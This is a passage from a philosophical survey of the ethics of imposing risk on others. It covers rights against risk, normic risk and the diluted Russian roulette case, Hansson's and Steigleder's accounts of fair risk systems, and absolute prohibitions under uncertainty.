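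The roulette example does little to answer Fried, who sets aside conduct that nearly everyone agrees the world would be better off without and focuses on useful activities that unavoidably endanger people. But the stricter rule differs from cost-benefit analysis for these activities too. Suppose a factory can make its goods 20 cents cheaper for a million customers by giving one neighbour a one-in-1,000 risk of death. The customers gain $200,000 and the neighbour's expected loss is $10,000, so cost-benefit analysis allows it, even with a tenfold multiplier on the loss. The stricter rule forbids it, because each customer's 20 cents is trivial beside $10,000. But when an activity spreads both its benefits and its risks widely, as the buses do, McCarthy's theory will usually give the same answer as a cautious cost-benefit analysis.

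### Countless small debts

McCarthy also holds that infringing a right, even permissibly, generally creates a duty to compensate its holder. *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (Holm, 2016) objects that this duty creates serious practical problems if every risk infringes a right. A driver who gives 1,000 people a one-in-50-billion risk of death would owe each of them a fiftieth of a cent. Finding them would cost far more than the 20 cents owed in total, and the driver would have to find and pay the people put at risk again after the next trip.

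McCarthy anticipates this and replies that a guarantee of full payment if they are injured already compensates people for bearing a risk, so most drivers never have to pay anything. Handfield and Pisciotta, in *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, defend his wider view that liability rests on imposing risks. But Holm argues that McCarthy's solution brings the paralysis back. One reason to think so is that drivers without savings or insurance can't guarantee full payment, so they would seem to leave a debt unpaid on every trip. Another is that even insured drivers can't compensate someone who dies.

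Another response is to deny that people who infringe a right always owe compensation. Spafford (2025), in *Rights Infringement, Compensation, and Luck Egalitarianism*, defends this view with a case in which an unforeseeable computer glitch sends an email giving someone permission to do something. The recipient does it, and the supposed sender suffers a large loss. The recipient has infringed the supposed sender's right, but it seems unfair to make the recipient, who was careful and blameless, bear the whole loss.

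This doesn't help McCarthy much. He already makes an exception for people who are reasonably unaware that they are infringing a right, but drivers know that driving is dangerous. He also needs the link between infringement and compensation, because it is his main evidence that the drug-taker infringes a right. As Spafford notes, philosophers who say that stronger reasons can override a right typically rely on this kind of evidence. If McCarthy says that only some infringements require compensation, he has to explain why taking the drug does and driving past a house doesn't.

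### Whose attitude to risk?

If we measure a risk by its expected harm, two people who face the same chance of the same injury count as equally burdened, even if one of them minds the risk much more. The philosopher Lisa Hecht, who led the Stockholm project on risk and rights, thinks this overlooks what rights are for. She builds on the interest theory, according to which rights protect people's important interests, so she treats the right-holder's attitude to risk as evidence of how strong the right is.

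Stockholm University's project description suggests a test adapted from Nozick, based on how much money would make someone indifferent between a safe option and a risky one. Suppose two neighbours each face a one-in-a-million risk of death from a factory. The first would accept the risk for $5, and the second for no less than $500. McCarthy's measure gives them equally strong rights, but on Hecht's proposal the second neighbour's right is much stronger. Hecht uses the payment only as a measure and doesn't claim that paying it would make the risk permissible.

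An obvious difficulty with the test is that people who need money will accept smaller payments. A poor neighbour might take $5 while valuing her life as much as anyone does, and accepting so little shouldn't weaken her right. Attitudes to risk are also ambiguous evidence. Someone who walks through a dangerous neighbourhood may not care much about being robbed, but protesters who risk prison under an oppressive regime may do so because they value freedom highly. The project description gives both examples and leaves open what can be inferred from such choices.

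Hecht also anticipates the objection that her account is unfair to people who take risks, since it makes harming them easier to justify. She answers that we should sometimes treat them like everyone else even if their rights are weaker, because we have reason to resist the people who would wrong them. That may be right when a stranger is deciding how much to sacrifice to save a risk-taker. It is less convincing as a reply to the risk-taker, who can still ask why her right should be weaker.

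For everyday risks, very cautious people are a bigger problem. If no sum of money would persuade someone to accept even a one-in-a-billion risk, the test seems to give that person a right that no benefit could outweigh, and so a veto over something as ordinary as a neighbour's use of a toaster. Hecht considers excluding unreasonable valuations, but sees that this might turn her account back into an objective one. Drivers also can't know how the strangers they pass feel about risk, so they would have to assume a typical attitude, which would probably bring them back to a measure much like McCarthy's.

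Hecht planned six papers, but she doesn't seem to have published the full account. The closest work is a talk, *Permissible Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices* (Hecht 2021), which argues that it is sometimes permissible to choose a riskier option for another person even if it doesn't maximise that person's expected utility, provided that the person can accept the justification. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022) discusses whether people who choose for others must defer to those others' attitudes to risk. Both works are about choosing on someone else's behalf. A driver who endangers pedestrians for her own convenience isn't doing that, so she would need a further argument to rely on the fact that some of them enjoy taking risks.

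## Can the line be drawn by something other than probability?

Suppose the roulette player has 100,000 six-chamber revolvers with only one bullet among them. The player picks a revolver at random, spins the cylinder, points it at the sleeping housemate and pulls the trigger. There are 600,000 chambers, so the chance of death is one in 600,000. If people have a right only against risks above one in 500,000, the player hasn't infringed it. Smith argues that the act still has all the signs of an infringed right, since the player's enjoyment can't justify it, a bystander may use force to stop it and the state may punish it.

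Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because the player can always add more revolvers. With about 167,000 of them, the sleeper faces the same one-in-a-million risk that McCarthy allows a Sunday driver to impose on a man living near the road. With 200 million, the risk is about as low as the risk from making toast. Expected value fails for the same reason, since with enough revolvers the game does less expected harm than making toast. Under the Risk Thesis, the game is an infringement, but so is making toast, so its supporters need another way to explain why only making toast is permissible.

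Smith is inclined to think even extreme force against the player would still be warranted. This is doubtful for very large numbers of revolvers, because killing the player would take a life to remove a tiny chance of a death. But the argument requires only the weaker claim that a bystander may surely knock the revolver aside, while nobody may knock the bread out of a neighbour's hand.

### Valuable activities and bad intentions

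Nozick knew of no satisfactory alternative to probability, but his remark about mines and trains suggests using an activity's value. On this view, the diluted game, unlike mines and trains, has too little value to be allowed. Smith reads him as also appealing to whether an activity is a normal part of people's lives, and objects that custom makes little difference. Toasting bread would not become like Russian roulette if hardly anyone owned a toaster. Nor does tradition improve the practice in Shirley Jackson's story "The Lottery", where a village regularly draws lots to choose someone to stone to death.

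Social value is a more plausible test than custom, but it doesn't fit the cases either. Someone who makes toast and throws it straight in the bin has produced nothing of value, yet the neighbours are still not permitted to break in and stop them. Nozick's suggestion works better as advice to a legislature about which risks to ban than as an account of the sleeper's complaint.

McCarthy, following Thomson, draws the line by intention. The point of playing Russian roulette on someone is to expose them to a risk of death, whereas a person making toast at most foresees such a risk. Holm's version distinguishes the two by the agents' reasons, since only the player acts partly because the act is dangerous.

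Smith gives a counterexample in each direction. In the first, someone offers a man with a broken toaster a slice of toast if he plays the diluted game on the sleeper. The man only wants the toast and has no wish to endanger anybody. If he accepts, he acts hardly any better than someone who plays for the thrill.

A defender of the intention view could say that the man intends the risk because he uses it as a means to his toast. Smith replies that he would then also intend the risk when he uses a toaster. But the cases seem to differ. If the other person is offering toast in exchange for the danger, the man wouldn't get it without the risk, whereas a perfectly safe toaster would brown the bread just as well. A small change to the example avoids this problem. Suppose the other person wants to film someone pulling a trigger beside a sleeper's head, and doesn't care whether any of the revolvers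 is loaded. The risk is now of no use to anyone, but taking the offer seems about as bad.

In the second counterexample, a man who doesn't want toast switches on his toaster solely to expose his neighbour to a small risk of death. This is malicious, but Smith finds it plausible that the act is still permissible. Even if it isn't, we would side with the man if the neighbour broke his fingers or smashed the toaster, and punishing the man would seem cruel. Intentions may affect how bad an act is, but they can't explain the moral difference between the diluted game and making toast.

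### Ranking possible worlds by normality

Smith's solution keeps a threshold but applies it to a different kind of risk. *Varieties of Risk* (Ebert, Smith and Durbach 2020) had proposed a conception of risk based on what would be normal, to be used alongside probability. An event is abnormal in this sense if it would need a special explanation, not merely if it is infrequent. *Epistemic anxiety and epistemic risk* (Newton 2022) gives the example of Iain, who is normally home by six. If he isn't, there must be some explanation, such as a breakdown or a stop for ice cream. A particular set of winning lottery numbers is far less likely than Iain being late, but it needs no special explanation, because some set has to come up.

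The measurement takes four steps:

1. Consider the possible worlds in which the person performs the act. A possible world is a complete way that things might go.
2. Rank these worlds by how normal they are. The most normal worlds, which call for the least explanation, have rank 0, the next most normal have rank 1, and so on.
3. Find the most normal world in which the act harms the person at risk.
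4. Subtract the rank of the most normal world in which the act takes place. The result is the harm's abnormality, and the lower it is, the higher the normic risk.

According to Smith's Normic High-Risk Thesis, a person has a right that others not act in a way that brings the abnormality of harm to that person below some threshold.

In Russian roulette, the bullet has to be in some chamber, and the firing position is as normal a place for it as any other. The sleeper therefore dies in at least one rank-0 world, so the abnormality of the death is 0. Adding revolvers adds rank-0 worlds in which the sleeper survives, but it doesn't remove any in which the sleeper dies.

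A death from making toast needs a lot of explaining. Something must start the fire, such as faulty wiring, something must help it spread, such as a gas leak, and there must be a reason nobody put it out or raised the alarm. Suppose, for illustration, that each of these adds one rank of abnormality. The death then has an abnormality of 3, and a threshold of 2 separates the game from making toast.

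| | One revolver | 100,000 revolvers | Toast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of death | 1 in 6 | 1 in 600,000 | 1 in billions |
| Abnormality of death | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Risk Thesis | Infringes a right | Infringes a right | Infringes a right |
| High-Risk Thesis, threshold of 1 in 500,000 | Infringes a right | No infringement | No infringement |
| Normic High-Risk Thesis, threshold of 2 | Infringes a right | Infringes a right | No infringement |

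Smith doesn't think that normic risk replaces probability. Doubling the number of revolvers halves the probability of death, so playing Russian roulette with 100,000 revolvers may be less bad than playing with one.

The account also rules out distributed risk, because abnormalities don't add up as probabilities do. Suppose that harm to Clara would have an abnormality of 2 and harm to David an abnormality of 5. The most normal worlds in which at least one of them is harmed are worlds in which Clara is, so harm to one or the other also has an abnormality of 2. A group therefore can't face a high normic risk unless at least one of its members does, and if they are all in the same position, they all do. If it would be normal for the landowner's chemical to harm people downstream, pouring it into the river infringes a million rights.

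### Do risks have to add up?

Most published criticism concerns normic risk in general, not the right that Smith bases on it. In *A unified theory of risk*, Hirvelä and Paterson (2024) imagine throwing a six-sided die or a twelve-sided die and losing a lot of money if it lands on 1. The six-sided die is obviously riskier. But a 1 would be normal on either die, so their normic risk is the same. By the same reasoning, Russian roulette with one revolver is no riskier, in the normic sense, than Russian roulette with 100,000.

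They also complain that too many outcomes count as maximally risky. On the original account, any outcome with an abnormality of 0 was maximally risky, so one bullet in six chambers posed as great a normic risk as six bullets. Smith (2026), in *Privileged worlds, additivity and maximal risk*, responds by extending the scale, giving negative scores to outcomes that would need explaining and positive scores to outcomes whose absence would need explaining. With six bullets, survival would need an explanation, such as a misfire, so death has a positive score. With one bullet, neither death nor survival would need explaining, so death scores 0. Smith considers even a score of 0 a very high risk when the outcome is death, so the verdict on roulette stays the same.

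The two dice still come out equally risky, and Smith accepts this. He argues that if risks add up, they also divide. Suppose the bullet is equally likely to be in any of 600,000 chambers and the risks must sum to one. Each chamber then has a risk of one in 600,000 on any additive measure, including Hirvelä and Paterson's own, which combines the proportion of worlds in which an outcome occurs with how similar those worlds are to the actual one. The argument seems right. A measure that rates the risk of the diluted game as high however many revolvers there are can't be additive, so Smith has to accept the result about the dice to keep his verdict on the game.

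Hirvelä and Paterson object that anyone who accepts two kinds of risk must say when each applies. Smith can say that normic risk determines whether an act infringes a right, and that probability affects how serious the infringement is. But probability would then still matter a great deal. Breaking the player's arm seems proportionate when there is one revolver and much less so when there are 200 million, although the normic risk is the same.

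The thesis also needs to account for severity, because as stated it has one threshold for every injury. Pushing onto a crowded train may well bruise somebody, and no special explanation would be needed if it did, so on this thesis the passenger infringes a right. Smith could use the extended scale to say that people have a right against acts that might bruise them only when *escaping* a bruise would need explaining. That right would cover punching someone but not pushing onto the train.

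### Harms that are abnormal but likely

A harm can call for a special explanation and still be quite probable. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023), in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?*, make this objection to a related theory of Smith's, according to which decision-makers may ignore sufficiently abnormal outcomes. They imagine a playground paint that causes cancer only in children with some abnormal condition. If the condition is abnormal but common, the theory seems to let an official ignore a high probability that a child will die.

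Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* answers that abnormality depends on the evidence. A high reading of radon, a radioactive gas, would need special explanation if thorough tests had cleared the building materials, but not merely because such materials usually release very little of it. Likewise, an official who knew that many children had the condition could hardly treat a case of cancer as needing special explanation. Smith does accept that people may ignore some extremely bad outcomes. His example is a drive to the shops that ends in a collision with a diplomat's car, which derails urgent negotiations and leads to nuclear war.

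This reply deals with the paint, but it doesn't help with large numbers of accidents. Suppose a delivery company's vans cover five billion miles a year. At the American average of about two pedestrian deaths per billion miles, they will kill about ten people. Each death would need some explanation, such as a distracted driver, so each has a high abnormality. Because abnormalities don't add up, it would be just as abnormal for the vans to kill anyone at all. But if the deaths are independent, a year without any would be surprising, since the chance of one is about one in 22,000.

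Smith accepts a result of this kind in a version of the river case where fences and trespassing laws keep people away from the water, but somebody will probably get in anyway and be harmed. This is easier to accept than the same result for a van, because the river victims ignored the fence, while pedestrians hit by a van may have done nothing wrong.

Smith mentions in a footnote that one could hold both High-Risk Theses at once, so that a high risk of either kind infringes a right. This would cover a tenant whose boiler had a one-in-ten chance of killing her through some strange chain of faults. The probabilistic threshold could also be fairly high, because the normic one already covers the diluted game. But distributed risk is still a problem for the combined view. If the vans endanger 100 million pedestrians equally, each has a one-in-ten-million risk, which is below any threshold that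 anyone has proposed.

### What counts as needing an explanation?

The abnormality of a harm also depends on how we describe the act. A fatal fire would need a lot of explaining if we describe the act as making toast, but less if we describe it as making toast in a toaster that gave off sparks the day before. Smith thinks the right descriptions are clear enough in his examples, but says that a complete theory would need a principled way to choose them. This problem is much like the reference class problem for probabilities, so the normic account doesn't avoid that difficulty.

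Whether chance events need explaining is also unclear. Lundgren and Stefánsson point out that some cancers result from random fluctuation, so these cancers might be as normal as a losing lottery ticket. But by Smith's own account of what makes a delay abnormal, a bus delayed by random variations in traffic seems to need an explanation.

If chance events don't need explaining, some harmless-looking devices will infringe rights. An atom of uranium-238 has less than a one-in-six-billion chance of decaying in the next year, but as Hirvelä and Paterson note, it would be perfectly normal if it did. Suppose toasters had always worked so that the decay of one particular atom would cause a fatal fire next door. Using one would pose the same normic risk as playing Russian roulette, but would be no more likely to kill anyone than using an ordinary toaster. It is hard to believe that the neighbours would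 have a right against one toaster and not the other. A defender of the normic view could say that the atomic toaster makes the neighbours take part in a lottery with their lives. That complaint would be fair against someone who designed the toaster to create that lottery, but less fair against someone who only used it to make toast.

### Why would people have such a right?

Smith's main argument for the normic right is that it sorts the cases correctly. He offers only a tentative explanation of why people would have it, based on responsibility. If making toast did kill the neighbour, the person making it would not be fully responsible, because the death would be partly due to faulty wiring or a gas leak that they didn't know about and couldn't control. The roulette player would be fully responsible for a death, however many revolvers there were.

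This explains why we would blame the player more if the sleeper died. It is less clear why it should determine the sleeper's rights, since a right is supposed to protect its holder, and the sleeper loses just as much in either case.

Two cases from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard might suggest that normic risk matters to potential victims too. In the first, a bomb in a crowded area will explode if a particular set of lottery numbers comes up. In the second, the bomb will explode only if the weakest horse wins the Grand National by ten furlongs, the worst football team left in the FA Cup beats the best by ten goals, and the King says a sentence in Polish in his next public speech. Pritchard thinks we should prefer the second bomb even if both are equally likely to explode, and it is also the less risky one on the normic account.

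But suppose the second bomb is ten times as likely to explode. Someone who lives nearby and wants to survive should now prefer the lottery bomb, although its normic risk is still higher. So a right against normic risk doesn't closely match people's interest in staying alive. Perhaps it instead protects their interest in not having others gamble with their lives. That seems close to what is wrong with the diluted game, but Smith would then have to explain why this interest gives people a right when a greater danger of being killed sometimes doesn't.

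## Can mutual exposure to risk justify it?

Probability and normality describe the danger that one person's act poses to another, but not what the endangered person does or gets in return. The neighbour next door probably makes toast too, and most of the people a driver endangers either drive or rely on others who do. The legal philosopher Charles Fried thought this mutual exposure could justify everyday risks. He argued that people would rather let one another impose normal risks of death than live under a ban on all such risks. Fried pictured the result as a common pool of risk, which people contribute to by bearing risks and draw on by imposing risks in pursuit of their own ends.

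Nobody tracks how much risk each person imposes and bears, which makes pooling risks easy but not quite fair. Someone who drives 30,000 miles a year imposes ten times as much risk as someone who drives 3,000, though both may bear much the same risk from other people. Nozick's objection concerns people who never impose these risks at all, such as a child who is killed by a car. Every adult once faced the same risks as a child, and every child who grows up will be free to impose them on other children. Neither fact helps a child who dies before growing up, and Nozick thought neither did much to remove the unfairness.

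A better reply is that children gain from other people's driving long before they can drive. Lorries bring their food and ambulances take them to hospital, so a child may well be safer in a town with traffic than in one without it. But this reply changes the theory, because the justification is now the benefit each person gets from the whole system, whether or not they ever endanger anyone.

### A fair system of risks

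Hansson builds on this idea, starting from a prima facie right not to be put at risk by other people's actions. Other considerations can outweigh this right, and Hansson calls the problem of identifying them the exemption problem.

Hansson (2000), in *Seven Myths of Risk*, objects that professional risk analysts disregard individuals when they weigh total benefits against total risks, as in cost-benefit analysis. A polluting factory might benefit Sweden as a whole even though the people living near the factory bear the entire health risk and get very little of the money. Hansson contrasts this with economists' use of the Pareto standard, under which one person's gain can't make up for another's loss. Using both approaches treats a poor person badly, because rich people can object to giving her their money, but she can't object to breathing their smoke if they profit enough from it. Hansson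 overstates the contrast, since economists also do cost-benefit analysis, but his complaint about the factory's neighbours stands. He wants anyone who endangers a person to justify exposing that particular person, not just to show that the risk is worth taking overall.

In that talk, Hansson held that, exceptional cases aside, the right should give way only when this is in the exposed person's own interest. This rule would stop all traffic if applied to one act at a time, so Hansson later loosens it in stages. The first change lets people exchange the same risk, so that drivers may endanger one another if each of them gains more from the arrangement than they risk. But this allows people to trade only "apples for apples". Suppose one factory endangers its neighbours to make a product that they don't use but a distant group does, while another factory endangers that group to make something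 the neighbours use. Each group benefits from the other's exposure. The second change allows such exchanges, including much longer chains of them.

The third change adds fairness. Hansson imagines a society in which one class leads a protected life while another does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society. The system benefits everyone, but few people would call it acceptable. Hansson's final rule is therefore that no person should be exposed to a risk unless the risk is part of "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her ...".

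In 2003 Hansson wrote that the right can be overridden *if* the exposure is part of such a system. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of research that makes viruses more dangerous, quotes this sentence but inserts "and only if" in brackets. The insertion makes a fair system a necessary condition too, as does the "unless" in the 2004 rule.

Hansson's entry on risk in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which cites both the 2003 article and the book *The Ethics of Risk* (2013), gives a further version. It adds that a fair system may have to remove, or compensate for, social inequalities that disease and disability cause. This addition can help victims whom nobody can identify. In one of Hansson's examples, a chemical raises the rate of leukaemia among 1,000 people from 1 per cent to 1.5 per cent. About fifteen of them fall ill, and no doctor can tell which ten would have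 done so anyway. A scheme that supports everyone with leukaemia will reach the five whose illness the chemical caused.

### Drivers and a plant's neighbours

To see how the criterion works, imagine five towns of 1,000 people each, and count a death as a loss of $10 million, as before. In Hilltop, everyone drives. Each resident has a one-in-50,000 chance per year of being killed by someone else's driving, which is close to the average American's chance of dying as a pedestrian. That is an expected loss of $200 a year. Each resident gains $3,000 a year from the town's traffic.

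A chemical plant in Riverside exposes each of the town's 1,000 residents to the same one-in-50,000 risk, which amounts to an expected loss of $200 per person. Nobody in Riverside uses what the plant makes, but each of the 4,000 people in the other towns gains $375 a year from it. A risk analyst who weighs totals will approve the plant, because the total benefit is 4,000 × $375 = $1.5 million and the total expected loss is 1,000 × $200 = $200,000. Under Hansson's criterion, the answer depends on what other risks and benefits the towns exchange.

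| | Exposed person's benefit | Expected loss | Net | Best-placed person's net | Hansson's criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic in Hilltop | $3,000 | $200 | $2,800 | $2,800 | Allowed |
| Riverside's plant, with no others | $0 | $200 | −$200 | $375 | Forbidden |
| A similar plant in each town | $1,500 | $200 | $1,300 | $1,300 | Allowed |
| All five plants in Riverside | $1,500 | $1,000 | $500 | $1,500 | Forbidden |

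If Riverside's plant is the only one, its neighbours lose. If every town has a plant that serves the other four, each person gains 4 × $375 = $1,500 and has an expected loss of $200, so everyone benefits equally. If all five plants are in Riverside, its residents still gain overall, but much less than anyone else. Only the fairness condition rules out this arrangement. Comparing total benefits with total expected losses doesn't distinguish it from the previous one, because the totals are $7.5 million and $1 million in both.

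Payments could equalize the gains. If everyone in the other four towns paid $200 a year, each Riverside resident would receive $800, and all 5,000 people would be $1,300 better off, at least until somebody in Riverside died. Hansson doesn't define "equitable", however, so it is unclear whether fairness requires exactly equal gains. *Agent-Centred Nuclear Safety Principles for Small Modular Reactors* applies a list of seven questions about risk that Hansson drew up with a colleague, Hermansson. Two of the questions are whether the distribution of risks and benefits is fair and whether redistribution or compensation could make it less unfair. But on this approach, what counts as fair depends on which moral theory one adopts, so the criterion needs a theory of distributive justice. This is a real gap, but it is better to argue about distributive justice than about whether the threshold should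 be one in 100,000 or one in a million.

### Steigleder's alternative

Steigleder doubts that mutual exposure is what makes driving permissible, since some pedestrians and cyclists never drive and so don't impose the same risk on drivers. If the exchange may include other kinds of risk, it is hard to tell whether they add up to the same amount for everyone. The first point is a better objection to Fried than to Hansson, who requires only that the cyclist benefit from the system. The second applies to Hansson as well, because we don't have figures like those in the table for real towns.

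Steigleder instead proposes balancing people's right not to be exposed to unjustified risks against a right to do some things that endanger others. Forbidding an act because it might cause harm certainly restricts the agent, but the harm might never have happened. Steigleder therefore classes some risks as risks to freedom (F-risks), which people may generally impose. All others are risks to well-being (W-risks), which people may impose only for a special reason.

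There are two kinds of F-risk. In the first, harm is unlikely and would be minor and temporary, or easy to make up for. Someone may drink coffee while reading a borrowed book if they can afford to replace it, but not if it is a signed first edition. In the second kind, the harm could be severe but the agent can control the danger. Steigleder's examples are careful driving and using a gas stove in good repair. An attentive driver who follows the rules can be sufficiently certain of not killing a pedestrian who also follows them, but an inattentive driver imposes a W-risk.

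This seems to capture the difference between making toast and playing roulette fairly well. The person making toast can watch the toaster and unplug it, but the roulette player spins the cylinder in order to give up control, and adding more revolvers doesn't restore it. The word "sufficiently" is a problem, though, because control makes a death less likely without ruling it out. Careful drivers have strokes, and small children don't follow the rules of the road. Steigleder therefore still needs to say how much certainty is enough, which looks like the High-Risk Thesis again.

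W-risks need one of three justifications. The people at risk may have given informed and voluntary consent, or someone else's more important right may take priority. The third justification, which Steigleder calls normative inevitability, is closest to Hansson's. It allows a risk that belongs to a social practice if the practice protects everyone's rights better than doing without it would. For example, a society may run courts, even though they will sometimes convict innocent people, if the courts protect everyone's rights overall and take precautions against mistakes.

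Steigleder spells out conditions that Hansson covers only with the word "equitable". Society must act as an insurer for the people who are harmed, and those who gain most from the practice must contribute most. The people who bear the greatest risks, or at least their descendants, must also be able to leave that position.

The two theories can disagree about the plants. If the five towns made fertiliser and medicines, and insured one another against the pollution, both theories would probably allow one plant in each town. If the plants made perfume, Hansson's criterion would still allow them, provided everyone enjoyed the perfume enough. Steigleder doesn't let some people endanger others merely to increase their own opportunities, so to allow the plants he would have to show that perfume-making is part of some practice that protects rights. He thinks a market economy might be such a practice,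 but adds that this wouldn't justify every risk people take within one.

### What each person could reject

Oberdiek tests whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle that allows a risk. This test comes from contractualism, a moral theory developed by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Objections come from individuals, so small gains to many people can't be added together to outweigh one person's serious complaint. Someone in Riverside could reasonably reject a principle that put all five plants there, because spreading them out would save each person in Riverside $800 and cost each person elsewhere only $200.

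Contractualists disagree about whether a person's objection should be based on their prospects before the act or on what happens to them afterwards. Basing objections on prospects gives much the same results as Hansson's criterion. Every Hilltop resident expects to gain $2,800 a year from traffic, so beforehand nobody has much to object to. But traffic will kill a resident about once every fifty years, and no other resident's convenience compares with the loss of a life. If objections depend on outcomes, the victim can therefore reject a principle that allows driving, and the problem of paralysis returns.

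The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two versions of a choice people make without knowing their own position in society, one by Rawls and an earlier one by the economist John Harsanyi. In Harsanyi's, each person assumes an equal chance of being anyone and picks the society with the highest expected utility. Such a person would be indifferent between one plant per town and five plants in Riverside, since the average gain is $1,300 either way. In Rawls's version, people choose the society whose worst position is best. They would spread the plants out, because the worst-off person then gains $1,300 instead of $500. That is the fairer answer, but the encyclopedia expresses doubt that these imaginary choices can tell us much about actual risks, which the people of Riverside face knowing where they live.

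### Belonging, benefits and opting out

Hansson's approach works best for a society whose members all depend on one another, but it is often unclear who counts as a member. Jotwell's review of Oberdiek's book notes that most of us are both agents and potential victims, but that people who never drive are more vulnerable and may deserve more protection. In tort law, George Fletcher makes this kind of imbalance the basis of liability. A non-driver in Hilltop still benefits from deliveries. But if smoke from Riverside drifts over a border to a village that buys nothing from the five towns, the villagers get no benefit from the system, and Hansson's criterion leaves their right in full force. This seems correct for a heavy polluter. But the criterion would also let the villagers object to a one-in-a-billion risk, which makes it as demanding as an absolute right in their case.

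The criterion also needs a baseline for judging whether the exposed person is better off. With all five plants, Riverside's residents are $500 a year better off than they would be with no plants anywhere, but $800 worse off than with one plant in each town. Hansson's example of the two classes shows that comparing the system with life outside society is too easy a test. Steigleder compares the system with the available alternatives, and follows Rawls in accepting some inequality when a more equal distribution would leave even the worst placed worse off.

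Even a good system can include needless risks. Suppose Riverside's plant could halve its emissions by spending $10,000 a year on a filter. That would reduce the residents' expected losses by $100,000, but the exchange between the five towns benefits them even without the filter. If only the system needs justifying, the plant may leave the filter off. Hansson can avoid this conclusion by pointing out that the system overrides the residents' right but doesn't cancel it. They would then keep some claim against the plant, most plausibly to cheap precautions like the filter. Steigleder says more directly that justifying a practice doesn't justify every risk in it.

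The argument also depends on what may count as a benefit. If only greater safety could make up for a risk, nobody would be allowed to drive to the beach. If money can make up for it too, poor people will end up with most of the danger, because smaller sums make more difference to them. Steigleder discusses a worker who accepts dangerous chemicals as the only way to support a family. The worker's choice may be rational, but it doesn't entitle the employer to skip affordable safety measures. Likewise, a poor town that welcomes a polluting plant gets a real benefit from the jobs, but the owners may still be taking advantage of the town's lack of other options.

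Suppose everyone in Hilltop plays the 100,000-revolver version of roulette once a year on a sleeping neighbour. Each person's expected loss is about $17, and each gets $50 worth of enjoyment from playing. The game is fair and benefits everybody, so Hansson's criterion seems to permit it, even against neighbours who have never agreed to take part. Most people would still want the players to ask first. Hansson does say that consent and intention affect how we should judge a risk, but his criterion includes neither. It needs something like McCarthy's rule that people should seek consent unless asking is too burdensome. Under that rule the players would have to ask, since they can easily wake the sleeper.

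Finally, some people would rather not belong to the system. Imagine a woman in Hilltop who hates cars, grows her own food and would sooner die at home than call an ambulance. If she is the judge of her own advantage, traffic doesn't benefit her. On the "only if" reading, nothing then overrides her right and she can stop everyone else from driving, so the veto problem returns. If other people decide what is good for her, Hansson is no longer treating her as the "sovereign individual" his theory was meant to respect. On the weaker reading, a fair and beneficial system is one thing that can override her right, and there may be others, such as the burden that a ban would place on 999 drivers.

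The weaker reading is more believable, but it means Hansson's criterion doesn't fully solve the exemption problem. It also leaves the woman with less than she was promised, so the town should presumably do something for her. *Agent-Centred Nuclear Safety Principles for Small Modular Reactors* lists Hermansson and Hansson's questions, which include how much say the people exposed to a risk have in it and whether they have all the relevant information. Hilltop could give her a say in where the cars go, and perhaps keep a few streets free of them. This would inconvenience the drivers, but far less than giving up their cars would.

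## How do absolute prohibitions apply when the outcome is uncertain?

Risk is a problem for duties as well as rights. It affects any theory on which some kinds of act are wrong in themselves, and the problem is most serious for absolutists, who hold that certain duties bind whatever the consequences. A typical absolute prohibition is "never intentionally kill an innocent person". Kant thought the duty to keep promises was absolute, and Elizabeth Anscombe thought it was always wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person.

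Everyday risks are less of a problem for a rule against intentionally killing innocent people than for a right against risk. A driver may kill a pedestrian but doesn't intend to, so the rule doesn't forbid the drive. The rule is harder to apply when someone intends to kill but isn't sure whether the target is innocent.

### The two skiers

In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, Frank Jackson and Michael Smith (2006) imagine a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot the skier dead. The skier may be trying to kill the ten or may not know they are there. Suppose one may kill a murderer to save others, but may never kill someone who endangers them innocently.

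If any chance that the skier is innocent forbids shooting, nobody may ever shoot, because there is always some chance. The same standard would forbid nearly all killing in defence of others and, applied to Anscombe's rule, would forbid imprisoning anyone. If only certainty of innocence forbids shooting, the prohibition never applies, because nobody is ever quite certain of that either. The obvious compromise is a threshold, so that one may not shoot if the chance of innocence is above, say, 5 per cent.

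The case can be extended with a second skier on another slope, who is about to bury a different ten people. Each skier has a 3 per cent chance of being innocent, independently of the other. The threshold allows shooting each skier, considered separately. But the chance that both are guilty is 0.97 × 0.97 = 0.9409, so shooting both carries a 5.91 per cent chance of killing at least one innocent person. The threshold therefore seems to forbid shooting both.

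Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, explains why this is so odd. He argues that if it is right to do A whether or not one does B, and right to do B whether or not one does A, then it is right to do both. Two acts can each be fine when doing both is not. For example, if cutting either of two wires defuses a bomb but cutting both sets it off, one should cut only one. In that case, whether it is safe to cut one wire depends on whether one cuts the other. By contrast, shooting one skier makes no difference to the other's guilt or to the other avalanche.

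Huemer points out that many absolutists would allow killing even an innocent skier in defence of others, so he prefers the example of criminal trials. He also shows that the problem extends beyond killing. Suppose someone thinks that one artistic masterpiece is worth more than any amount of poverty relief. Two artists each need $10,000, and each one's chance of producing a masterpiece is slightly too small to count. Each gift is then a mistake, because the money should have gone to the poor. But the two gifts together have a high enough chance of producing a masterpiece, so making both is best.

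A defender of the rule could say that it forbids only killing someone *as* an innocent person, and that the shooter knows he has no such aim, since people may be surer of their intentions than of the facts. Huemer replies with the example of a pilot who bombs a city to frighten the enemy into surrendering. The pilot doesn't care whether the inhabitants are innocent, because his plan would work just as well if they were all soldiers. The rule must still condemn him, so it has to cover killing people whom one has good reason to think innocent. Its defender must then specify how good that reason has to be.

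### Where would a threshold come from?

A threshold also needs a justification. Tarsney (2018), in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, notes that Jackson and Smith press this complaint in a later chapter, *The Implementation Problem for Deontology* (2016). Tarsney offers an answer that doesn't require multiplying anything. Suppose a man has tickets to a big game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house that afternoon. He can't remember, and he can't reach her. If he is an absolutist about promises, he ranks the four possible results as follows, from best to worst:

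1. He promised, and he paints.
2. He didn't promise, and he enjoys the game.
3. He didn't promise, and he spends a duller afternoon painting.
4. He promised, and he goes to the game.

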